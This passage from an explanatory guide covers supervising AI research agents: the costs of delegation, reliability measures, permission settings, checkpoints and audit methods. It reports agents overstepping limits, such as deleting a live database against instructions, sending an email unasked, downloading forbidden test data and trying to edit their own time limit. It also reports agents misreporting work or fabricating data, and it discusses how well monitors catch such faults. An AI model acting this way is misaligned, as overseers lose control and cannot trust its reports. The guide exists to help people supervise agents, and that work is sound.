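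People can easily hand over those decisions by accident. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using a language model to list the decisions in each session and attribute them to the user or the agent. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as what code to write. That division is sensible for much software, but in data analysis an execution decision can change the finding, as dropping the 212 pupils might.

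### What it costs to delegate and check

If the supervisor can put rough numbers on a task, the expected cost of delegating it and checking the result is:

b + k + p[dr + (1 − d)H]

Here b is the time to brief the agent and k is the time to check its work. The agent makes a serious error with probability p. The supervisor catches a share d of those errors, and each one takes time r to repair. Each missed error does harm H, which the supervisor also has to express in hours.

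The following figures are illustrative. Briefing the agent takes half an hour and checking its work takes an hour and a half. The agent gets the task wrong 20% of the time, the researcher catches 80% of the errors, and a repair takes 3 hours. A missed error wastes 40 hours of later work. The expected total time is 0.5 + 1.5 + 0.2 × (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 40), or about 4.1 hours.

If the researcher skips the check, the expected time is 0.5 + 0.2 × 40 = 8.5 hours. Doing the task by hand takes 6 hours and has a 5% chance of an unnoticed error, so the expected time is 6 + 0.05 × 40 = 8 hours. The table also includes a researcher who catches only 40% of errors, and a task where a missed error wastes 400 hours, perhaps because it leads to a retraction.

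| Expected cost in hours | A missed error costs 40 hours | A missed error costs 400 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate and catch 80% of errors | 4.1 | 18.5 |
| Delegate and catch 40% of errors | 7.0 | 50.2 |
| Delegate without checking | 8.5 | 80.5 |
| Do it by hand | 8.0 | 26.0 |

How well a person catches errors can determine what they can safely delegate. If a missed error wastes 40 hours, both researchers should delegate. If it wastes 400, the one who catches 80% of errors should still delegate, but the one who catches 40% should do the work by hand, even though the agent and the task are the same. At 400 hours, delegating saves time only for someone who catches more than about 71% of errors. For the weaker checker to break even, the agent's error rate would have to fall from 20% to about 10%.

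The formula also gives a limit on how long to spend checking. A check is worthwhile if it takes less time than pd(H − r), the time that catching errors is expected to save. In the first example that is 0.2 × 0.8 × 37, or about 5.9 hours, so 90 minutes of checking is well within the limit.

In practice these quantities affect one another, because people check less carefully when automation has been consistently reliable. Suppose a new version of the agent halves the error rate to 10%, but the researcher checks less carefully and catches 40% of errors instead of 80%. On the 400-hour task, the expected loss rises from 18.5 hours to about 26, even though the agent has improved.

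The formula ignores the time a supervisor wastes redoing sound work. If the researcher redoes one sound result in five, at 3 hours each, that adds about half an hour. The formula also treats a 1% chance of losing 400 hours as equivalent to a certain loss of 4, which will seem wrong to anyone whose career could not survive a retraction. Nobody knows H to the nearest hour, but knowing which column of the table a task belongs in is often enough.

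### Estimating how often the agent fails

Published success rates can give a first guess at p if they cover the kind of task being delegated. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents affect its own research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for users.

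The rates also change quickly. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 46% without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. Someone who last tested an agent in the spring may now be doing work by hand that an agent could do.

If the other figures from the 40-hour example stay the same, delegating a task with a 79% success rate takes about 4.2 hours on average. At a 25% success rate, it takes 9.8 hours, which is longer than doing the task by hand. Both figures assume that the researcher misses a fifth of the failures. If the agent's code crashes whenever it is wrong, the researcher will catch every failure, and the average time at a 25% success rate falls to about 4.3 hours. A low success rate can therefore be tolerable when failures are obvious and quick to repair.

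OpenAI's figures come from its own researchers, agents and code. Those researchers presumably chose which tasks to hand over, so the rates may not hold for the tasks they kept. The rates differed by 54 points between tasks. A biology laboratory could reasonably expect its own rates to vary by task too, but not to match OpenAI's.

*Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents* (Gu, 2026) proposes showing users how well each model does on each type of task, instead of a single overall ranking. Gu sorted questions from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers, into 30 types and found that knowing the type helped predict which answer people would prefer. For types where people often declared a tie, the system could add a second model as an auditor. The idea is sensible, but ties are ambiguous because two excellent answers can also tie. People's preferences between chatbot answers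 are also weak evidence of whether an agent can finish an analysis.

The supervisor's own log is usually more relevant. It needs to record only the type of task, the agent's version, whether the result was sound, and how the supervisor found out. Small logs can mislead, though, because an agent that fails a quarter of the time still has about a 6% chance of producing ten good results in a row.

A log also contains only the errors that somebody caught. If the agent fails 20% of the time and the researcher catches 40% of the failures, the logged error rate will be 8%. On the 400-hour task, the researcher would then expect delegating to take up about 21 hours and go ahead, when the true figure is about 50. People who check badly will tend to overestimate how reliable their agents are. One remedy is to have someone occasionally recheck a few randomly chosen accepted results much more thoroughly.

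### Consistency across repeated runs

An average success rate also doesn't show whether an agent fails on particular tasks or fails unpredictably. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this by running agents five times on each task. They tested 15 models on GAIA's 165 assistant tasks, which require web browsing, file handling and reasoning, and on 26 simulated customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark.

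Their measure of outcome consistency takes the agent's success rate on each task, doubles it, subtracts 1, squares the result and averages over all the tasks. A task where the agent always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task where it succeeds half the time scores 0. Suppose one agent always succeeds on eight tasks out of ten and always fails on the other two, while another succeeds 80% of the time on every task. Both average 80% success, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second 0.36. The first agent is much easier to work with, because the supervisor can learn which two tasks not to hand over.

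Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency in every model. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many models also did worse when the experimenters reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, though most coped well with technical faults such as a tool that failed to respond. A supervisor testing an agent should therefore repeat the task and vary the wording. The newest models in the study date from mid-2026, so the scores may already be out of date.

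Newer models still have the problem on much simpler tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when all 16 answers had to be right, from four attempts at each of four versions of a question.

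If mistakes were random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all 16 answers right only about 61% of the time. The models did better than that because their mistakes clustered on particular questions. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on every attempt, and half from questions it got right only some of the time. Repeating a task will expose inconsistent answers, but it can make a consistently wrong answer look trustworthy. Switching to another model may not help either, since 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version in one set of spatial puzzles.

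Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly, and they tested single answers without tools, so the percentages do not carry over to an agent analysing data. Misread images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which is a reason for caution before asking an agent to take numbers from a published chart.

### Why the agent's confidence is a weak guide

An agent that could flag which of its results to check would save people a lot of work. Rabanser and colleagues call this ability predictability and divide it into two parts. Calibration is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. For example, a well-calibrated agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it states 80% confidence. Discrimination is whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails.

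An agent can be well calibrated without discriminating between its successes and failures. If it succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the supervisor choose which results to check. To measure discrimination, Rabanser and colleagues compared every success with every failure and counted how often the agent had been more confident about the success. An agent that reported random confidence would score about 50%.

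They asked each agent to rate its confidence after it finished a task. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, which partly answers Tomašev and colleagues' warning that models tend to be overconfident even when wrong. Discrimination had generally improved on the customer-service tasks, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than their predecessors. Research tasks are probably closer to GAIA, because they are open-ended and can go wrong in more ways.

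The wording of an answer is no more reliable a guide. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the failures examined, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues did not examine how often the models hedged when they were right, so a hedge may be weak evidence of an error. A supervisor can look harder when an agent expresses doubt, but a confident answer still needs the usual checks.

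### Harm, and whether anyone can undo it

A supervisor often has more control over H, the harm from a missed error, than over the agent's error rate. If the agent works on a copy of the data, a bad deletion takes a few minutes to undo. If it drafts an email without sending it, a false claim stays in the drafts folder. In the earlier table, cutting H from 400 hours to 40 reduces the weaker checker's expected loss from 50 hours to 7, without any improvement in the agent or the researcher.

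People can also object to what an agent did even when it made no error. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, asked 20 computer science undergraduates to complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can run commands, edit files and send messages. The students used it to find a payment deadline, email a professor, compare internship offers, plan a schedule and check which version of an assignment to submit. After each task, they rated the agent on scales from 1 to 5.

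Students trusted the agent least with the email, which it wrote and sent without showing them first. Average trust was 3.10 for this task and between 3.80 and 3.95 for the others. Students also wanted the agent to ask before acting more than they did on other tasks (4.65, compared with 2.40 to 2.85). All 20 mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking, though most thought the email itself was adequate or good.

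Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret," in which the user accepts that the agent did the work competently but regrets that it acted without explicit permission. It also occurred on a smaller scale when the agent surprised eight of the students by saving a schedule as a file.

One student admitted telling the agent to send the email but still thought something should have made it wait for a review. The student had not known where they wanted the limit until the agent crossed it, which is a good argument for thinking about limits beforehand.

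The cause of the regret is less clear. Pochampally and colleagues suspect the combination of an irreversible action and an outside audience, because checking the assignment had higher stakes but did not produce the same reaction. However, for the assignment, the agent only identified the right file without submitting it, so the students may have been reacting to the difference between advice and action. The email also had the lowest rating for success, at 3.70, so its quality may explain some of the lost trust. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the possible causes.

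### Whether the supervisor would recognise a bad result

Before delegating a task, the supervisor should be able to say what a wrong result would look like and where they would see it. For a regression table, "I'd compare the number of pupils in the table with the number in the original file" is a much better answer than "I'd read it through". That comparison would have exposed the 212 missing pupils.

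Anthropic's data suggest that users get better results from an agent when they know the subject. Sessions reached "verified success", meaning success with hard evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and 28% to 33% of the time when the user was rated intermediate or above. In sessions that ran into trouble, the rate was 4% for novices and 15% for experts. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so a researcher may need only a working knowledge of a method to supervise an agent that uses it.

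The comparisons are between different people, and the measures overlap. A language model judged expertise partly by what users asked the agent to verify and how often they corrected it, so the "experts" may have been people who supervised well for reasons other than expertise. Novices may also have succeeded without leaving hard evidence of it. On a looser measure that counted partial success, the gap was smaller, at 77% for novices and 91% to 92% for the rest. Because Anthropic judged the sessions from their transcripts, a session could count as a success even if it contained a flaw that neither the user nor the agent noticed.

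A supervisor who can't describe a bad result has a low d, however much general experience they have. They can split the task further, find a colleague who knows the method, or do the task themselves. Tomašev and colleagues point out that when the consequences are serious, monitoring an agent may cost so much that it is cheaper to give the work to a person.

Some choices have no wrong answer, like those on which experts deferred to the agent in the farming trial. For these, the researcher can write down a preferred option and a reason before seeing the agent's recommendation. The agent may still change the researcher's mind, but there will be a record of the change.

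### Setting permissions and checkpoints

Agents may not reliably stop to ask when they should. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on short scenarios in which they could act, ask permission, request a missing fact or refuse. The models were fairly cautious when judging a proposed action, but all ten stopped to ask less often when they had to carry out the same tasks with tools. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, for example, chose to ask permission in 47.5% of its judgements but stopped to ask in only 4.2% of its attempts at the tasks.

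The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause of the drop is unknown. But the drop means that asking an agent "would you check with me before deleting anything?" is a poor way to find out whether it will.

Written rules worked much better. When Pochampally gave three of the models explicit policies, they chose correctly between acting and asking 97% to 100% of the time. In simulated shop tasks where they could use tools, they attempted nothing unauthorised at any of the 17 decision points. The cases were clear-cut and mostly artificial, but the results suggest that "do not send any messages" is a better instruction than "use your judgement about messages".

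Narrow requests also helped. The models were 78 to 100 percentage points less likely to choose an action when the user's instruction did not call for it, for example moving a meeting when the user had asked only to look for clashes. But they hardly reacted to whether other people would see the result. The students in the email study may have cared about that a great deal, so it is worth writing down a rule for anything that goes to other people.

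An agent may not follow a written rule. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to. When an action would do serious, permanent harm, it is safer to withhold the access the agent would need, for example by not giving it an email account so that it can't email the schools.

If the agent asked for approval at every step, people would learn to click through the prompts, much as clinicians dismiss drug warnings. Pochampally and colleagues suggest setting permissions by type of action. The agent might always ask before sending an email, never ask before searching files, and ask once about writing files. They warn that if the settings become too complicated, people may allow everything or forbid everything. For the exam-score job, a short plan would be enough.

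| Task | Could the researcher spot an error? | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Remove duplicate records | Yes, by comparing pupil numbers | Work alone on a copy of the file |
| Decide which pupils to exclude | Only with knowledge of the scheme | List unusual cases, then stop |
| Run the regression | Yes, if the researcher chose the model | Work alone, then report the number of pupils used |
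| Write up the result | Partly, by comparing the text with the table | Write a draft |
| Email the schools | Yes, but too late | Nothing, and no access to email |

Checkpoints belong before actions that nobody can undo and before decisions that a lot of later work depends on. In this job, the most important one comes before the regression, because every later number depends on which pupils are in the file. Longer jobs will usually need several. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that, over six months, more than half of the successful agent tasks at OpenAI that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. A researcher who starts a job of that length and leaves for the day should expect to find it stuck or finished badly.

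The supervisor also has to answer the question the agent asks. In Pochampally's tests, the agent acted on a plain "yes" after 97.5% of simple permission requests but after only a third of questions about timing, because "yes" doesn't specify when to act.

Tomašev and colleagues note that monitoring can be continuous, periodic or triggered by an event. A trigger is useful when the supervisor can't predict which step will go wrong but can say what would be alarming. The researcher could require the agent to pause before excluding more than 30 of the 3,000 pupils (1%). Dropping 212, about seven times that limit, would have triggered the pause before the agent ran any regressions.

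## Checking an agent's work and deciding when to step in

A rule to pause after 30 exclusions helps only because the researcher foresaw that the agent might drop pupils. Nobody can write such a rule for every mistake, so the supervisor also has to know which mistakes agents tend to make, where to look for them, and what to do after finding one.

### How research agents go wrong

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two "AI scientist" systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which take a research task and produce a finished paper. They invented the task so that neither system could have seen it in training. The systems had to build a model that could tell whether a string of coloured shapes obeyed a hidden rule. The researchers looked for four faults also found in human research.

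One problem was a poor choice of benchmark, the dataset used to test a method. Each system had to pick four datasets out of 20 that varied in difficulty. In 82% of the runs where it made a choice, Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list, although the experimenters had shuffled the order. The AI Scientist v2 chose evenly across difficulty levels, but when it was given the best existing score on each dataset, the share of easy datasets it picked rose from 18% to 47%.

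Data leakage happens when information from the test data gets into a model's training, so that its score overstates how well it will do on new cases. To catch it, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so that a model trained without leakage could score no more than about 80% or 70%. Neither of the two systems they tested used the test data in training. But in four of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100% because it had used only part of the data or had made up new data, which its papers sometimes didn't mention.

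The experimenters also supplied two equally valid measures of success and arranged the noise so that one made the results look better. Neither system consistently picked that measure, but their choices were arbitrary. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape-based measure in all 20 runs where the instructions listed it first. When the colour-based measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 sometimes replaced both measures with its own.

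The most serious fault was selecting results by their test scores. Luo and colleagues took sets of five candidate experiments and reversed their test scores, giving the best score to the candidate with the worst training results. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that candidate before the swap, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%. Test scores should play no part in this choice, because picking the best of many results favours lucky ones. For example, twenty analyses of pure noise have a 64% chance of producing at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% level.

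Both systems date from 2025 and ran on models that are now old, so the percentages will have changed. The selection fault may last longer because it comes partly from a design choice that a better model alone would not change. Both systems show test scores to the component that picks the winner.

Agents also misbehave in ways that have little to do with statistics. Mittal and colleagues sorted 6,623 Reddit complaints, mostly about coding agents, into 23 types. These included agents running on without progress (15% of complaints), ignoring an explicit instruction (13%), reporting actions they never took (10%), and working outside the task (7.5%). These shares describe what people post about, and they did not correlate with how many of the team's 73 survey participants had experienced each type.

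| Failure | How it might look in the exam-score job | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Convenient choice of data | The agent analyses only the schools with complete records | The list of schools in the original file |
| Data leakage | A model that predicts exam scores uses marks awarded after the exam | The code that builds the variables |
| Misused metric | The agent reports pass rates when the request was for average scores | The request, side by side with the table |
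| Best of many runs | The agent tries 12 regressions and reports one | The log of every run |
| Undisclosed substitution | The agent tries its script on 500 pupils and never returns to the full file | The number of pupils in the table |
| Acting outside the task | The agent writes to a school about missing scores | Sent messages and changed files |
| Claiming a check it never ran | The summary mentions a test that has no output | The log, at the point where the test should be |
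| Running on without progress | The agent tries to install the same package 40 times | Elapsed time and cost |

Keeping such a list to hand is better than relying on memory. When Mittal and colleagues asked participants to recall a failure before showing them any examples, only about half described a specific one, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 types. After reading examples, participants reported having experienced all 23 types between them.

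### What the finished paper leaves out

A reader of the final report would never see most of what the table's right-hand column lists. Luo and colleagues measured how much this matters. For each of their four faults, they assembled 200 research projects, half of which contained the fault. They planted any fault that the systems had rarely or never committed. The auditor was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rather than a person.

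| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed projects that the auditor flagged | 47% | 78% |
| Sound projects that the auditor flagged | 44% | 30% |
| Overall accuracy | 51% | 74% |

With only the paper, the auditor flagged sound projects almost as often as flawed ones. Access to the logs and code made it better at telling them apart for all four faults. The detection rate for results selected after the fact rose from 32% to 67%, probably because the logs include the weaker runs that the paper leaves out.

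A 30% false-alarm rate is still high. Half the projects in this test were flawed. If only one in ten were, fewer than a quarter of the auditor's flags would be right. A skilled person might do better than this model, but still couldn't see a discarded run in a paper that doesn't mention it.

The supervisor should therefore make sure that the agent keeps a trace before giving it serious work. Developers of research agents often don't publish one. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 research systems and found that 83% came with public code, but only 38% with the traces or random seeds that someone would need to reproduce a run. (A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices.)

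A trace can be too long to read in full. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Nobody will read that much for every question, so the supervisor has to know what to look for.

### A right number from a wrong method

Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to use data from videos of fruit flies to compare how fast the flies moved with a small light on and off. The laboratory's method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent produced a tidy file with numbers within the permitted margin, and it passed.

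The team checked the agent's steps and found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average. The laboratory called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

The agent's procedure is a problem even though the answer was correct. It could give a badly wrong answer for the next group of flies, and it discards the differences between flies, which a scientist needs in order to say how certain the result is. No check on the final number could have distinguished this agent from one that had followed the method, but asking how many flies had contributed to the average would have exposed the problem at once.

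Passi and Singh conclude that effective oversight has four conditions. Knowledge means understanding the task and the agent's weaknesses. Here, that includes knowing that the average has to start from individual flies. Observation means being able to see and interpret the agent's intermediate steps. Control means being able to direct the agent, for example by requiring a table of results per fly before it continues. Intervention means stepping in soon enough to fix the problem.

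Intervention depends on control, knowledge and observation, since a pause button is useless to someone who can't tell when to press it. In the products that Passi and Singh observed, developers had concentrated on intervention and some control but neglected knowledge and observation. Separating the four also helps explain why someone missed an error. A biologist who never opened the intermediate file needs a different remedy from a programmer who opened it and saw nothing odd.

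Observing an agent's work does not require reading all of it. In another task, the agent had to label each moment of a fly's walk according to whether a leg was on the ground or swinging. Ryo, the project's lead researcher, checks this by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs over two seconds. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines do anything else, something has gone wrong before the labelling starts.

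The plot is a good check because its expected shape follows from how flies walk and doesn't depend on the agent's account of its work. It also takes only seconds. A similar check for the exam scores would be to plot each pupil's score against their score from the previous year. Pupils who did well last year should mostly do well this year, so if the plot is a shapeless cloud, the agent has probably matched pupils to the wrong records.

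Ryo's plot won't show every error. The programming language Python numbers the first frame of a video 0, while MATLAB numbers it 1. An agent that passes data between the two can shift every label by one frame, and the plot will still look plausible. To catch this error, Ryo needs a different check, such as comparing the labels for a few frames with the video itself.

### While the agent is running

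Before the agent starts, the supervisor should write down what would make them stop it. It is harder to set a fair limit later, when the agent is two hours in and seems nearly done. Useful limits are things someone can observe and count: more than 30 pupils excluded, any change to a file outside the project folder, the same error three times, or an hour with no new result. Claude Code's automatic permission mode has such a rule. If the mode blocks three of the agent's actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

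The agent should not be able to change these limits. Passi and Singh recount that when experiments by an early version of The AI Scientist ran past their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit.

Once the agent is running, the supervisor needs to watch only a few cues. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 experienced developers supervising agents on their own projects. The developers alternated between monitoring the agent and doing something else, such as planning the next task or watching YouTube. One described reading the output for a while, leaving, and stopping the agent if something looked badly wrong when they returned.

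That is sensible for work that is easy to undo. For longer jobs, it is safer to decide beforehand when to check, such as straight after the data cleaning. Suppose a check takes 15 minutes and catching a fault then saves four hours of repairs. The check is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above one in sixteen, or about 6%. If the supervisor would recognise only half of the faults, the chance has to be above one in eight.

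If a cue looks wrong, the supervisor has five main choices.

| Choice | When it makes sense | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The cue is within its limit, or the fault is cosmetic | Any fault the supervisor has misjudged spreads into later steps |
| Narrow the task | The approach is right but the agent is doing too much | Time to write tighter instructions, and perhaps some useful work the agent would have done |
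| Rewind to a saved version | The supervisor knows which step went wrong | All the work since that step, including the good parts |
| Restart | The plan was wrong, or nobody can tell how far the fault has spread | The whole run, with no guarantee that the next one will be better |
| Escalate to someone else | The supervisor can't judge the fault, or it affects other people | A colleague's time, and a delay while the agent waits |

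Fixing a small fault by hand, as several of the developers did, may be quickest. The time already spent on a run should not affect the choice. Suppose a job has ten steps of an hour each, and the supervisor discovers after step 8 that step 4 was wrong. Restarting takes ten more hours, and rewinding to the end of step 3 takes seven. Redoing only step 4 and then running steps 9 and 10 takes three, but this is safe only if steps 5 to 8 did not use step 4's result.

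Narrowing the agent's task works best when the new instructions are concrete. One developer quoted by Park and colleagues writes a "change contract" that lists the files the agent may edit, the behaviour it should produce and the things it must leave alone. But repeated corrections can make matters worse. Another developer complained of "scope drift over long sessions", in which the agent builds on its own earlier assumptions with each fix. After two or three failed corrections, rewinding probably takes less work than trying another.

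Rewinding an agent's work requires saved versions. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă et al., 2026) describes a research agent that saves its state at every step. While building a model to predict the effects of protein mutations, the agent downloaded the test data, despite instructions to avoid it. The team traced the download to a particular round, restored the version saved at the end of Round 5, blocked the relevant web addresses and continued from Round 6. Without the saved version, they would have had to discard the earlier rounds too.

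Before rewinding, a supervisor should save a copy of the trace, which may be the only evidence of what went wrong. Rewinding restores only files, so if the agent has already emailed the schools, somebody has to write to them again.

### When the work is finished

Reviewers do better to start from the original request and data. The agent's summary is a bad place to begin because it directs their attention to what the agent included.

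1. Compare what went in with what came out. If the file had 3,000 pupils, how many are in the regression?
2. List every file the agent changed and every message it sent. One of Mittal and colleagues' participants adopted this habit after an agent went beyond its task.
3. Trace each main claim from the sentence to the table, and from the table to the code that produced it. If the summary mentions a check, find its output in the log.
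4. Count the analyses the agent ran and compare the total with the number it reported.
5. Run the final script again on a clean copy of the data.
6. Change one choice that could have gone either way, such as the rule for outliers, and see whether the conclusion holds.

The first two steps take only minutes. The later ones are worth doing when an error would have serious consequences. Asking the agent to explain what it did is a poor substitute for any of these steps. Passi and Singh warn that such explanations can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. Asking for the file and line where something happened is more useful, because the supervisor can look it up.

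When an agent's work contains too many similar items to check them all, a person can check a random sample. Suppose the agent has also sorted 2,000 written comments from teachers into categories, and 5% of them are in the wrong category. The chance that 59 randomly chosen comments are all in the right category is 0.95^59, or about 5%, so checking 59 comments gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

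For an error rate e, a person needs ln(0.05) / ln(1 − e) checks, rounded up, to have at least a 95% chance of finding an error. This is roughly 3 / e. The formula assumes that the person recognises every error they look at, so someone who misses some has to check more.

| Share of items that are wrong | Checks if you recognise every error | Checks if you recognise 80% | Checks if you recognise 40% |
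|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 36 | 74 |
| 5% | 59 | 74 | 149 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 748 |

A sample with no errors doesn't prove that all the work is correct. If 60 of the comments (3%) are in the wrong category, a sample of 59 will miss all of them about 17% of the time. If the sample does turn up an error, the supervisor should correct it, work out what kind of error it is, and look for others like it.

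The sample should also come from the original list of 3,000 pupils, because a sample from the agent's cleaned file cannot include anyone missing from that file. If a researcher picks 59 pupils from the original list and looks for them in the cleaned file, there is a 99% chance that at least one will be absent. The supervisor should draw the sample with a random number generator rather than let the agent choose examples.

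Sampling doesn't help with decisions the agent makes only once, such as which regression to run. Those need the individual checks listed above.

### Prompts, long sessions and several agents

Supervising an agent takes attention, and some approval systems waste it. By default, Claude Code used to ask for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve.

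Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so the high rate alone is little evidence of how carefully users check them. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, once in each session, replaced the text of a prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, but it fits the older research on complacency.

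The company also ran the same commands through an automatic check, which blocked 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so having a tired person review the commands that got through would have added almost nothing.

Three limitations weaken this evidence a little. Anthropic sells the product and was arguing for a change in its default settings. The testers were working in a test environment and might have been more careful with their own files. The comparison also counts only the dangerous commands that each side stopped, so the 89% doesn't measure the ability to tell dangerous commands from safe ones. Still, a catch rate of 13.6% is too low to treat a click on "approve" as evidence that a person reviewed the command.

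People are more attentive when the question is worth asking. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Some of those rejections are probably changes of mind rather than errors they caught, but they suggest that users do read plans. In August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic check the default for individual and team subscribers. This frees users' attention, but the check is designed to catch commands that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment, not mistakes such as dropping 212 pupils from a copy of a data file.

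*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study Anthropic published in February 2026, found that experienced users of its products supervised agents differently from new users. New users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 or more sessions did so in over 40%, according to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes them as stepping in when something seemed unusual.

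The two figures don't establish that experience teaches people to stop approving every step and start watching for trouble, though it may. Someone who approves each action has less need to interrupt, so both figures could reflect a single change in habits. Some of the change may also be a matter of taste. The study's text, as reprinted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), points out that manual approval was the default and that users may have been adjusting the product to suit themselves. People who reach 750 sessions are also unlikely to be typical, and the figures don't show whether the interruptions came at the right moments.

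A supervisor who runs several agents at once has even less attention to give each one. If five agents each produce work every hour that takes 15 minutes to check, the supervisor has 75 minutes of checking to do per hour, so either unchecked work piles up or the checks get shorter.

The agents' questions pile up too. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) analyses this with a mathematical model in which several agents share one person. Each agent lacks one piece of information and can search the records for it, ask the person, or get on with work that doesn't depend on it.

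Searching becomes less promising with each failure. If p is the chance that the records contain the answer and α is the chance that one search finds it when it is there, then after k failed searches the next one succeeds with probability

pα(1 − α)^k / [1 − p + p(1 − α)^k]

With p at 60% and α at 50%, the first search has a 30% chance of success. The chance falls after each failure, to 21% for the second search, 14% for the third and 8% for the fourth, so at some point it is better to ask than to search again.

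Wang and colleagues found that an agent with plenty of other work can do better by asking sooner, because it can do that work while it waits. They also proved that no method that ranks questions by looking at one agent at a time always gives the best order, since the cost of answering one question depends on which others are waiting. In simulations, their method, which considers agents in pairs, cut total costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules.

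A supervisor can't do that calculation while working, but can approximate it by telling agents to raise questions early and carry on with other work, then answering first whichever question is holding up an urgent task. In the model, the person's answers are always correct. In practice, someone answering questions from five agents will get some of them wrong, which is a reason to run fewer.

### When another AI can do the checking

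If people can't read everything an agent produces, another AI might read it for them. The best evidence for this comes from Queen and colleagues, who built "audit agents" that can search the complete saved record of a research project.

In one test, researchers took 50 claims from an agent's research and altered 25 to make the results look better. They graded auditors using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the false claims and penalises flagging true ones. The strongest auditor scored 0.965 with access to the record of the agent's work, but 0.268 with only the report.

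They also tested whether audit agents help people. Eight reviewers each had an hour to find errors that the team had planted in a research paper. Four had only the paper and the code, and found an average of 0.25 planted errors. The other four also had the saved record and an audit agent, and found an average of 3.5. With so few reviewers, the size of the gap is uncertain. Because the same four people got both the record and the agent, we also can't tell how much each helped, though a person could hardly have searched that record in an hour without help.

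The reviewers still had to use their own judgement. Of the 33 problems that the assisted group reported, 14 matched a planted error. Some of the rest may have been real faults that nobody had planted, but not all of the audit agent's suggestions were sound. In one session, the agent reported a numerical error but withdrew the claim after the reviewer pointed to a figure that contradicted it.

The organisation of the record also mattered. Three auditors examined the work of an ordinary coding agent, which had left its logs and files in one unstructured folder. All three missed that the report had dropped an important warning. The warning was that the agent had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it. The evidence was in the folder but spread over several experiments.

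These tests all check whether a report matches a record. The evidence is much less encouraging on whether models can judge if the research was a good idea. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, that is barely distinguishable from luck. The estimate for humans was 77%.

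Judging by the 77% figure, experts also disagree about research proposals, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible opinions. Even so, a supervisor has no good reason to let a model decide which of two research directions to pursue. A review requested in general terms can also miss a fatal flaw, as happened in the employee-turnover task.

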